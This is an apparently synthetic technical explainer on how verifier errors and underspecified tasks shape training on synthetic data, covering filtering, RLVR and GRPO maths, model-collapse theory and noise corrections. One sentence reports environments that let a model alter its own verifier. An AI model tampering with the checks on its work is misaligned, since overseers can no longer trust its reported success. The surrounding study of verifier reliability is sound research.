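# Effects of Imperfect Verifiers and Underspecified Tasks on Learning from Synthetic Training Data

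## How synthetic tasks teach a model, and where the signal goes wrong

Synthetic training data is text that software, usually a language model, generates for training language models. Much of it now consists of tasks, such as working out a sum, fixing a bug, or converting a folder of files. Each task comes with a verifier, a program or another model that automatically checks the result, so a developer can collect and grade many attempts without paying anyone to read them. Training moves the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, so when the verifier accepts bad work or rejects good work, the model learns from those errors too.

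### The parts of a synthetic task

A synthetic task has a statement that the model reads and a verifier that checks its work, often against a reference answer. It also has an environment, meaning the files, programs and tools the model works with, though a maths question may not need one. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 602 tasks for training models to work at a command line. Its pipeline uses a language model at each stage, to rewrite a rough idea as a precise statement, then build the environment, write a reference solution as a runnable script, and write tests that record a reward of 1 or 0. Each stage uses the output of the earlier ones, which keeps the tests from looking for files that do not exist.

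Because a model wrote every part of the task, the parts can be inconsistent, so developers check them against one another. The pipeline in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution earns a reward of 1 under the generated tests. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) also attaches three failure cases to each task, which the verifier has to reject. These checks detect a verifier that fails the reference solution, but they cannot detect a test that passes the reference solution and fails every other valid one. They also cannot detect a wrong reference answer if the tests contain the same mistake.

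The environment can also be broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of generated websites, found that only 48.6% of the tasks in the raw environments could be completed by a sequence of actions within a set limit. Failure on the other tasks carries no information about the model's skill.

### Two uses of a verdict

In filtering, a model attempts each task several times. The developer discards the rejected attempts and fine-tunes the model on the accepted ones, which means training it further to reproduce them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning.

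The other use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The trainer samples a question, the model generates several answers, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An update then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model.

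Filtering and RLVR can be nearly equivalent. Zhou and colleagues point out that REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement learning method, amounts to fine-tuning on the accepted responses when rewards are only 0 or 1. The algorithms that most RLVR projects use also make rejected responses less likely. If the verifier rejects a good response, filtering only loses an example, but these algorithms train the model to avoid that response. Both approaches reinforce a bad response that the verifier accepts. Ordinary filtering draws all its responses from the starting model, whereas RLVR draws them from the current one, so earlier verdicts affect which responses the verifier checks next.

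### Four sources of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness by a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that always gives the correct reward. A false positive is a wrong response that the actual verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. What counts as correct still depends on the aim of the task. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

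**Wrong verifier logic** makes the program do something its developer did not intend. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four verifiers for maths answers. One accepts any number within a relative tolerance of 0.0001 of the reference, so it gives a false positive when the reference is 10,000 and the answer is 10,001. Another accepted an expression but gave a false negative when the same expression ended with a full stop.

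**Some verifiers check a simplified heuristic instead of the real goal.** The code works as its developer intended, but it measures something easier than success. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that compares final answers but fails to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". They tested three popular rule-based verifiers and found that more than 99% of the answers these accepted were right, but that on average they accepted only 86% of correct responses. A heuristic that is looser than the goal can instead accept failures. A test that only checks for an output file will accept an empty one, and unit tests that cover few cases will accept programs that fail on the rest.

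A task's reference answer can be wrong. Suppose a task asks for 17 × 24 and the stored answer is 418. A verifier that compares answers correctly will still reject the right answer, 408, which is a false negative. It will also accept 418, a false positive, but this matters only if the model gives that answer. Well-known datasets contain such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

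Underspecified task statements mostly cause false negatives, in which the tests reject a valid solution. For example, a task says to save a cleaned table as a CSV file, and the tests open `/app/output.csv`. A model that saves the table as `/app/cleaned.csv` has followed the statement but fails. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues require a full path for every input and output file. They also warn that tests written after the reference solution can easily overfit to it and reject other valid solutions. Such tests also enforce a requirement missing from the statement. False positives occur when a statement has two readings and the tests encode the one its author did not intend.

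Gupta and Joshi also list environments that let a model alter the verifier. This is a different kind of fault, because the original check may be sound.

### Error rates and Youden's J

Two rates describe how often a verifier errs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Take an invented batch of 1,000 responses:

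| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Wrong responses | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The false-negative rate is 80/400, or 20%, which leaves a true-positive rate of 80%. The false-positive rate is 60/600, or 10%. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$$

J also equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) credits the index to a 1950 paper by Youden and interprets it as a verifier's net power to tell good responses from bad. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts good and bad responses equally often has a J of 0. If J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. In this batch, a correct response earns an average reward of 0.80 and a wrong one earns 0.10, and J is the difference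 between them.

J weights false positives and false negatives equally, so a verifier with a 30% false-positive rate and no false negatives has the same J as one with a 30% false-negative rate and no false positives. J also doesn't depend on how often the model is right, but the share of accepted responses that are correct does. In the table, 320 of the 380 accepted responses are correct, or 84%. If only 50 of the 1,000 responses had been correct, the same verifier would have accepted 40 correct responses and 95 incorrect ones, and only 30% of the accepted set would be correct.

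### Random and systematic error

Egashira and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier error that can occur at the same rate. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the task and on features of the response, such as its format, a keyword, or how close it comes to the correct number.

The tolerance fault above shows that an average error rate can hide a systematic error. Xin gave that verifier 1,287 answers that were off by one, and it accepted 16% of them, all on tasks whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. A verifier that accepted 16% of such answers at random would have the same error rate, but the model could learn nothing from the verifier's mistakes, because no property of a response would make acceptance more likely. With a systematic error, some property does. If the model learns to produce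 or avoid that property, the verifier's error rates change during training, whereas under random error they stay constant.

Real verifier errors tend to cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 sets of eight responses, each set from one small model answering one maths question. Within a set, the errors had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean the verifier erred on all eight responses or none. Part of this correlation may come from question difficulty rather than from features the answers share, and Xin does not try to separate the two.

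### What one wrong verdict does to a group of eight

Most of the RLVR work in this field uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or a variant of it. GRPO scores each response against others that the model gave to the same task. The score is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of their spread. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines $\sigma$ with the group size as the divisor, and the figures below do the same. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so the bad steps in an accepted response become more likely along with the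 good ones.

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a task, and the first two are correct. If the verifier judges all eight correctly, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The table compares this case with one where the verifier wrongly accepts response 3 and one where it wrongly rejects response 2.

| Response | Correct verdicts | One false positive (response 3) | One false negative (response 2) |
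|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| 2 (correct) | +1.73 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 4 to 8 (wrong) | −0.58 each | −0.77 each | −0.38 each |

One wrong verdict changes all eight advantages. The false positive gives response 3 the same advantage as the two correct responses, whose advantage shrinks by a quarter. The false negative gives response 2 the same advantage as the wrong answers, and response 1 gets a larger advantage than before because it is now the only one accepted. The advantages of the two correct responses add up to 3.46 with correct verdicts, 2.58 with the false positive and 2.27 with the false negative. If six of the eight responses had been correct, the totals for the false positive and the false negative would be swapped.

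When all eight rewards are equal, every reward matches the average and every advantage is zero. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ so that the division still works.) The group then teaches the model nothing about the task, whether it solved it eight times or never. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of this for a group of size $G$ and a pass rate $p$, the share of the model's responses that the verifier accepts:

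$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same reward is under 1% at a pass rate of one half, 10% at one quarter, and 66% at one in twenty. Real groups often have equal rewards because many pass rates are near 0 or 1. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on school-level maths problems, it never solved 57.5% of a sample of them and always solved 22.5%. In one of their runs with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups had equal rewards. In Xin's groups of eight, the share was 65% to 67%, depending on the verifier. Xin adds that a group with zero advantage can still update the model, since many versions of GRPO include a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still applies.

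Some variants address the problem directly, such as DAPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe as filtering out groups with equal rewards. The verifier is also worth checking, because a faulty verifier can produce a row of zeros as easily as a weak model can. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on this kind of training, lists the code that extracts the answer among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

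Verifier errors can also move a group into or out of this state. If only one response in eight is correct and the verifier rejects it, the signal disappears. If all eight are wrong and the verifier accepts one, the accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are correct and the verifier rejects one, the rejected response gets −2.65, and the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

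## Theory of filtering: when an imperfect check improves generated data

Filtering helps only if the accepted examples are better than the full set the model generated. Whether they are depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong examples, how often it rejects correct ones, and how often the model was right before filtering.

### The share of accepted examples that are correct

Let $c$ be the generator's accuracy, the share of its responses that are correct. Correct acceptances make up $c \cdot \text{TPR}$ of all responses and wrong ones make up $(1-c) \cdot \text{FPR}$, so the share of accepted responses that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

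$$\text{precision} = \frac{c \cdot \text{TPR}}{c \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-c) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives the same formula for a classifier that tries to keep real data and discard a model's output.

Suppose a verifier has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If the model solves a set of tasks 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 180 correct and 80 wrong responses out of 1,000, so 69% of the accepted data is correct. If the model solves the tasks only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct and 98 wrong responses out of 1,000, so only 16% of the accepted data is correct. The same verifier can therefore be adequate on easy tasks and inadequate on hard ones. Pooling the two sets hides this problem, because 53% of the combined accepted data (198 of 376 responses) is correct.

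Dividing the correct acceptances by the wrong ones gives a simpler version of the formula:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that a response is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for this verifier. Youden's J (TPR − FPR) doesn't determine what share of the accepted data is correct. A verifier with a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.01 also has a J of 0.80, but its ratio is 81, and 62% of the responses it accepts on the hard tasks are correct. It rejects more correct responses, but a developer can usually replace them by generating more.

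Real verifiers differ widely in this ratio. The table applies the formula to the example above and to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for two verifiers. One is a language model checking answers to the MATH-500 set of maths problems, and the other is AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Precision at c = 50% | At c = 20% | At c = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
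| Example above | 0.900 | 0.100 | 90% | 69% | 16% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 71% | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.020 | 97% | 88% | 38% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects two in five correct responses but would produce the cleanest data at every level of difficulty. However, its false-positive rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

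The formula also treats the two rates as constants, but they vary. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's work without reference answers. The true-positive rate fell on harder problems, partly because the verifiers worked out their own answers and got them wrong. The false-positive rate depended more on which model wrote the solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. In their wrong solutions, weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, filtering with it would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 3.1 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger one. A better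 generator raises $c$, but the same verifier may remove very few of its remaining mistakes.

### Model collapse

Much of the theory of filtering grew out of research on model collapse, the decline that can occur when each model trains on the previous model's output. A model that learns from a finite sample misses some rare cases, so its output contains fewer of them, and the next model sees fewer still. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes early collapse, when the rare cases disappear, from late collapse, when the output has little variety left. It cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and an argument that researchers have used "model collapse" to mean several different failures.

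The effect of repeatedly training a model on its own samples depends on whether the old data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates two results for a model that repeatedly fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to its own samples. The variance shrinks to zero if each generation's samples replace the previous ones, but if the samples accumulate alongside the original data, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of its starting value, about 98% when each generation adds 100 samples. Accumulation limits the damage but adds no new information about the task. A verifier can add some, because its verdicts may depend on information the generator lacks.

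### A threshold for learning from filtered labels

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier has to be. In their model, each input is a point from one of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and the label names the cloud. A generator labels the points and gets a share $1-c$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps correct labels at the rate TPR and wrong labels at the rate FPR, deciding each case independently. A linear classifier then trains on the labels that remain. With unlimited data, the result depends on whether

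$$c > \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}}$$

If this holds, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on 100% of new points. If $c$ is below the threshold, it agrees on none, because it has learned the labels backwards.

The condition is equivalent to a precision above one half, meaning that most accepted labels are correct. With only two possible labels, a correct majority is enough because the errors average out over unlimited data. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, the generator must be right more than 10% of the time. A generator that is right 20% of the time would therefore produce a perfect classifier, even though 31% of the accepted labels are wrong. A generator that is right 2% of the time would produce a classifier that is always wrong, because most of the accepted labels would be wrong.

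The sudden switch from 0% to 100% comes from the assumption of unlimited data. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik et al., 2024) lets the number of input features grow in proportion to the number of examples, and finds a gradual change around the same threshold. It also allows synthetic inputs to differ from real ones, because a generator learns the distribution of inputs from a finite sample too. This difference lowers accuracy even when every label is correct, and a verifier that checks only labels can't remove it.

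El Firdoussi and colleagues tested how label errors affect Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 5,000 human examples, each pairing a safer response with a less safe one, and on up to 35,000 synthetic pairs. Before training, they swapped the two responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs, then filtered the synthetic pairs with simulated verifiers. A strong verifier kept 90% of the correct pairs and 20% of the swapped ones, while a weak one kept half of each, so its J was 0. Across this and their other tests of label errors, adding synthetic data steadily improved performance under strong verification. Under weak verification, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data.

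Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. After training on 200,000 examples, the model came within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right in only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer but not identify it, and a verifier can help by selecting that answer.

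Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers from scratch on the first one's output. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the generator even with 10 million examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that kept every correct answer and some share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator once that share fell to about 54%. By the precision formula, only about 32% of the accepted answers were then correct. This is well below the one-half threshold, but that threshold is for reaching perfect accuracy, which is much harder than beating a generator that is right a fifth of the time. Also, a wrong set of eigenvalues may be only slightly off, while a wrong label in the two-cloud model is the opposite of the truth.

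In their other experiment, a Llama-2 model learned to summarise news from an eighth of a dataset and then wrote summaries for all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human summaries produced a better model than training on the whole human-written set. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the resulting model also beat the original generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the new articles, which the generator had not trained on. Selection by Llama-3 did worse, about as well as random choice, even though Llama-3 was better at summarising. Skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to skill at checking another model's attempts. The measured acceptance rates, adapted for scores that aren't simply right or wrong, did track the results, and a developer can estimate them before training.

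### Bias, variance and repeated retraining

These results cover a single round of filtering, but developers often repeat the cycle. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of repeating it in linear regression, where an output $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ plus random noise, and the aim is to recover the true weights $\theta^\star$. The first estimate of the weights comes from a limited set of real data. That estimate generates synthetic outputs, a verifier accepts some of them, and the next estimate is computed from the accepted examples.

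The verifier has its own idea of the weights, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c$$

where $r$ sets how strict it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Its bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$. The model never sees $\theta_c$, only the yes or no verdicts. Still, the verifier discards outputs far from its own predictions, so the average of the surviving outputs moves towards them.

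This pull has two effects. An estimate from limited data would have come out differently with a different sample, and pulling every possible estimate towards the same point reduces that variance. If the point is in the wrong place, the pull also adds bias. For a single weight, leaving out smaller terms and measuring in units of the noise variance, one round changes the expected squared error as follows:

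$$\frac{1}{\mu^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m^2}{\mu^2} + \frac{m}{n_1} + b^2$$

Here $\mu^2$ grows with the amount of real data, and $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic examples. The factor $m$, which is below 1, measures how much the filter reduces the variance, and $b$ is the bias the filter adds.

If the initial error is 0.010, $m$ is 0.8 and the verifier accepts 1,000 examples, the error falls to 0.0072 without bias. A bias of 0.1 adds 0.010, which more than cancels the gain. Even with unlimited synthetic data, the round helps only if the bias is below 0.06. With ten times as much real data, the limit would fall to about 0.019, because a model that is already better needs a more accurate verifier to improve it.

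Over many rounds, the estimate moves towards $\theta_c$. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, it converges there, whatever the starting point. An unbiased verifier therefore leads the model to the true value, although this takes many rounds even with unlimited data. With a slightly biased verifier, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. A strongly biased verifier makes it worse than it was at the start. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point. A developer with a slightly biased verifier might do best to stop early, but would need some other measure of correctness to know when.

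Yi and colleagues saw a similar early gain in an image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. They retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic tenth of its output, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. It reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those 60,000 images. Generators with weaker verifiers levelled off early or got worse. A small language model, SmolLM2-135M, also improved at news summarisation over several rounds and then levelled off. Its filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so this experiment can't show how a language model would end up after repeated training with a biased verifier.

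### Thresholds and generation noise

In Yi and colleagues' analysis, every direction in the input space keeps the same number of examples after filtering, but real filters change the mix of questions as well as the quality of the answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) includes this effect by drawing the inputs at random. Its verifier has access to the true value and accepts any answer within $\delta$ of it. The generator adds random noise of size $\tilde\sigma$ to its predictions, much as a higher sampling temperature makes a language model's responses more varied.

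Filtering works best when the generator adds an intermediate amount of noise. With almost none, an answer passes only if the original prediction was already close. The accepted data is then mostly questions the model handles well, so training on it teaches little. With more noise, some answers land near the truth because the noise cancels the model's error, and the verifier accepts them. If training can change all the weights and the noise is large enough, the error left over from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, but too much noise makes the final estimate less precise.

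Making the threshold $\delta$ stricter can lower the error and then raise it again when training updates only some of the weights and freezes the rest, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do. Strict filtering leaves fewer examples, and the errors in the frozen weights then disturb the trained weights more. The best threshold can be close to the typical size of the errors in the frozen weights. In the theory, this trade-off disappears when training updates every weight and the noise is large enough, provided enough examples survive the filter.

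Sheen and Zhou also tested a linear model that predicts how similar people would judge two sentences to be. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold, whether they updated all the weights or half of them. The full-update result differs from the theory's simplest case, possibly because the human scores used as ground truth were noisy.

### When no verifier covers the whole task

Sheen and Zhou assume a verifier that has the right answer everywhere, and Yi and colleagues assume a single verifier that covers the whole problem. Qiao and colleagues object that such a verifier may not exist. A hospital or bank that can't share its records has to judge synthetic data against its own cases, which cover only part of the population. Valid examples of a kind missing from those cases look like errors, so the filter removes them.

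In one model of filtering, each generation keeps a fixed share of its samples, those closest to a local target. The average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even when all the earlier data stays in the training set. Without filtering, keeping the earlier data prevents this collapse, so the filter is the cause here. The variance falls as a power of the number of generations, quickly at first and then slowly.

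In experiments with image generators, Qiao and colleagues gave the filters a skewed set of reference images. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, two of three existing selection methods gave worse image quality than random choice, and the third was only slightly better. On faces, which resemble one another more, all three beat random choice. Filtering with a reference that combined information from ten data holders, without sharing their raw images, beat random choice on all the datasets tested.

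These filters rank samples by how closely they resemble a reference, whereas a unit test accepts an unusual program if it works. The objection applies more directly to tests that overfit to one reference solution and to model judges that score a familiar style higher. Precision doesn't measure this fault, because a verifier that accepts only correct answers has a precision of 100% even if it rejects every solution that uses a particular method. Besides shrinking the dataset, such false negatives make that method rarer in it, so the next model produces the method less often.

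### How language-model training differs

The theorem for the two-cloud model assumes that verdicts are independent. But verifier errors on real responses cluster, as seen in Xin's groups of eight, and more data doesn't average out an error that recurs on the same kind of question. Overall precision can then be well above one half while most of the accepted answers to some questions are wrong. A model flexible enough to treat those questions separately can learn the wrong answers to them while learning the right answers to the rest.

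The regression results assume that there is one true set of weights and that distance from it measures quality. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model, and that their framework reduces competing qualities such as accuracy and diversity to one number. A language model also learns from the steps of a response, and experiments with fine-tuning on wrong solutions show that a rejected response can still contain useful steps.

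All these analyses also treat rejected examples as simply absent, which is true of filtering but not of most reward-based training.

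## Theory of reward: when errors slow learning and when they redirect it

In reinforcement learning, rejected responses affect the model too, and a verifier's errors can compound over thousands of updates. Random errors mostly slow learning, as long as the verifier is better than chance, but systematic errors can cause the reward to rise while the model gets worse.

### The advantage gap

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. They follow a single task and track $p$, the probability that the model answers it wrongly. (In the earlier formula for groups with equal rewards, $p$ stood for the pass rate.) The verifier accepts correct responses at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, so the share of all responses that it accepts is

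$$a(p) = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$. GRPO subtracts the average reward, $a$, and divides by $\sigma$. On average, a correct response therefore has an advantage of $(\text{TPR}-a)/\sigma$ and a wrong one has $(\text{FPR}-a)/\sigma$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma(p)} = \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}$$

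If a verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, and the model is right 40% of the time, then $\sigma$ is 0.485 and the gap is 1.44, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier. A wrong verdict can still rank an incorrect response above a correct one within a group, but over many groups the correct responses score higher on average.

### Three regimes

To find how the gap changes $p$, Rad and colleagues give the model one adjustable number, a logit $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average update to $z$ is proportional to the gap times $p(1-p)$, because GRPO can only compare correct and wrong responses if the model produces both. The change in $z$ then moves $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly responds to its logit. With a learning rate $\eta$ and time $t$ counted in updates, the result is

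$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction:

- If $J > 0$, $p$ falls towards 0 and the model learns the task.
- If $J = 0$, $p$ has no tendency to rise or fall. It only drifts, because each group is a small random sample.
- If $J < 0$, $p$ rises towards 1 and training makes the model worse.

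Rad and colleagues call the switch at $J = 0$ a phase transition. They describe the effect of noise when $J > 0$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that it changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

With a perfect verifier, the equation simplifies to $dp/dt = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so learning is fastest when the model is right half the time. The model improves about 127 times more slowly on a task it solves 1% of the time, and it doesn't improve at all on a task it never solves.

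A fuller version of the model allows several correct and several incorrect approaches. When $J$ is positive, the most common correct approach takes over, even if the others are just as good and the verifier is perfect. A correct approach's share of the correct responses grows if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all such shares. If 60% of correct responses use algebra and 40% use a diagram, that sum is 0.52, so algebra's share grows and the diagram's shrinks. The incorrect approaches instead become more evenly spread, which slows their removal.

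### Why false negatives slow the finish

Noise also changes the shape of the learning curve. Late in training, when $p$ is small, the equation gives

$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 t^2} \;\text{ (perfect verifier)} \qquad\quad p \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t} \;\text{ (some false negatives)}$$

where $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the perfect verifier gets $p$ down to 1% at about step 200. A verifier with a false-negative rate of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 has a $J$ of 0.5 and a $\sigma_0$ of 0.4, so $p$ is about $8/t$ and reaches 1% at about step 800. (Solving the full equation from $p = 0.5$ gives 197 and about 900 steps.) To reach 0.1%, the perfect verifier needs about 630 steps and the noisy one about 8,000.

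The difference comes from GRPO's division by $\sigma$. When a model is nearly always right and the verifier makes no false negatives, almost every reward is 1, so the spread $\sigma$ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the penalty for the rare wrong answer. A verifier that rejects a fifth of correct answers keeps $\sigma$ at about 0.4 however good the model gets, which removes this magnification. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That fits the noisy verifier above when $p$ is 0.5, where $p$ falls half as fast as with a perfect verifier, but when $p$ is 0.01, it falls only an eighth as fast.

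False positives alone don't have this effect. If false positives alone lower $J$ to 0.5, $p$ reaches 1% at about step 280, compared with step 1,000 if false negatives alone lower it to 0.5.

Early in training, the order is reversed. Suppose a model is right 13% of the time and $J$ is 0.3. The advantage gap is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives, but 0.68 if they are all false positives, because accepted wrong answers then account for most of the spread in rewards. In groups of eight, the gap with false negatives is only about 25% larger, because that verifier rejects all eight responses in 73% of groups. Rad and colleagues trained a model that started at about this accuracy, and it did slightly better with false negatives. They cite the late-stage formulas in support, but those formulas imply the opposite. The larger advantage gap early in training is a better explanation.

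### When noise changes the end point

"Rate, not fate" assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. Leaving out a small constant, the accuracy $c$ after each round satisfies

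$$\frac{c_{k+1}}{1-c_{k+1}} = \frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{1-c_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma_k}\right)$$

where $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards in the current round. The reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer, and noise makes the multiplier smaller.

The size of the loss depends heavily on $\beta$. With a reference model that is right half the time and the same noisy verifier, with a $J$ of 0.5, accuracy settles at 74% if $\beta$ is 1, whereas with a perfect verifier it approaches 100%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, accuracy settles above 99.99% even with the noisy verifier. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium when they add the penalty to their own equation. The penalty also softens the phase transition. When $J$ is negative, it keeps the model from failing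 completely, but the model still ends up worse than the reference.

Real training runs also stop after a finite number of steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more compute closes the gap and found that the gap persisted.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can undo the average effect of random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a backward correction and a forward correction.

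The backward correction replaces each reward with an estimate of the reward that a perfect verifier would have given. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same idea, which comes from research on learning with noisy labels, and write it as

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ and a rejected one gets $-0.3/0.5 = -0.6$. The average reward is then $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$ for a correct response and $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$ for a wrong one. Individual rewards are still noisy, and the noise grows as $J$ shrinks. If both error rates are 0.45, $J$ is 0.1, so an accepted response gets 5.5 and a rejected one gets −4.5.

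This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel it by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the spread. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the true rewards' spread, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the spread.

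The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It reweights responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct verdicts. One such weighting gives an accepted response a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of $-(1-\text{FNR})$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct response then has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.5$, which is $-J$. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong responses, and correct responses gain because the probabilities must add up to 1. The calculation does not divide by $J$, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is poor.

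The developer still has to find the rates. Cai and colleagues send some of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected to a small language model, and use its verdicts to estimate the false-negative rate during training. El Mansouri and colleagues measure both rates beforehand on examples with known labels. To estimate $J$ to within a relative error $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, their bound asks for

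$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\alpha}$$

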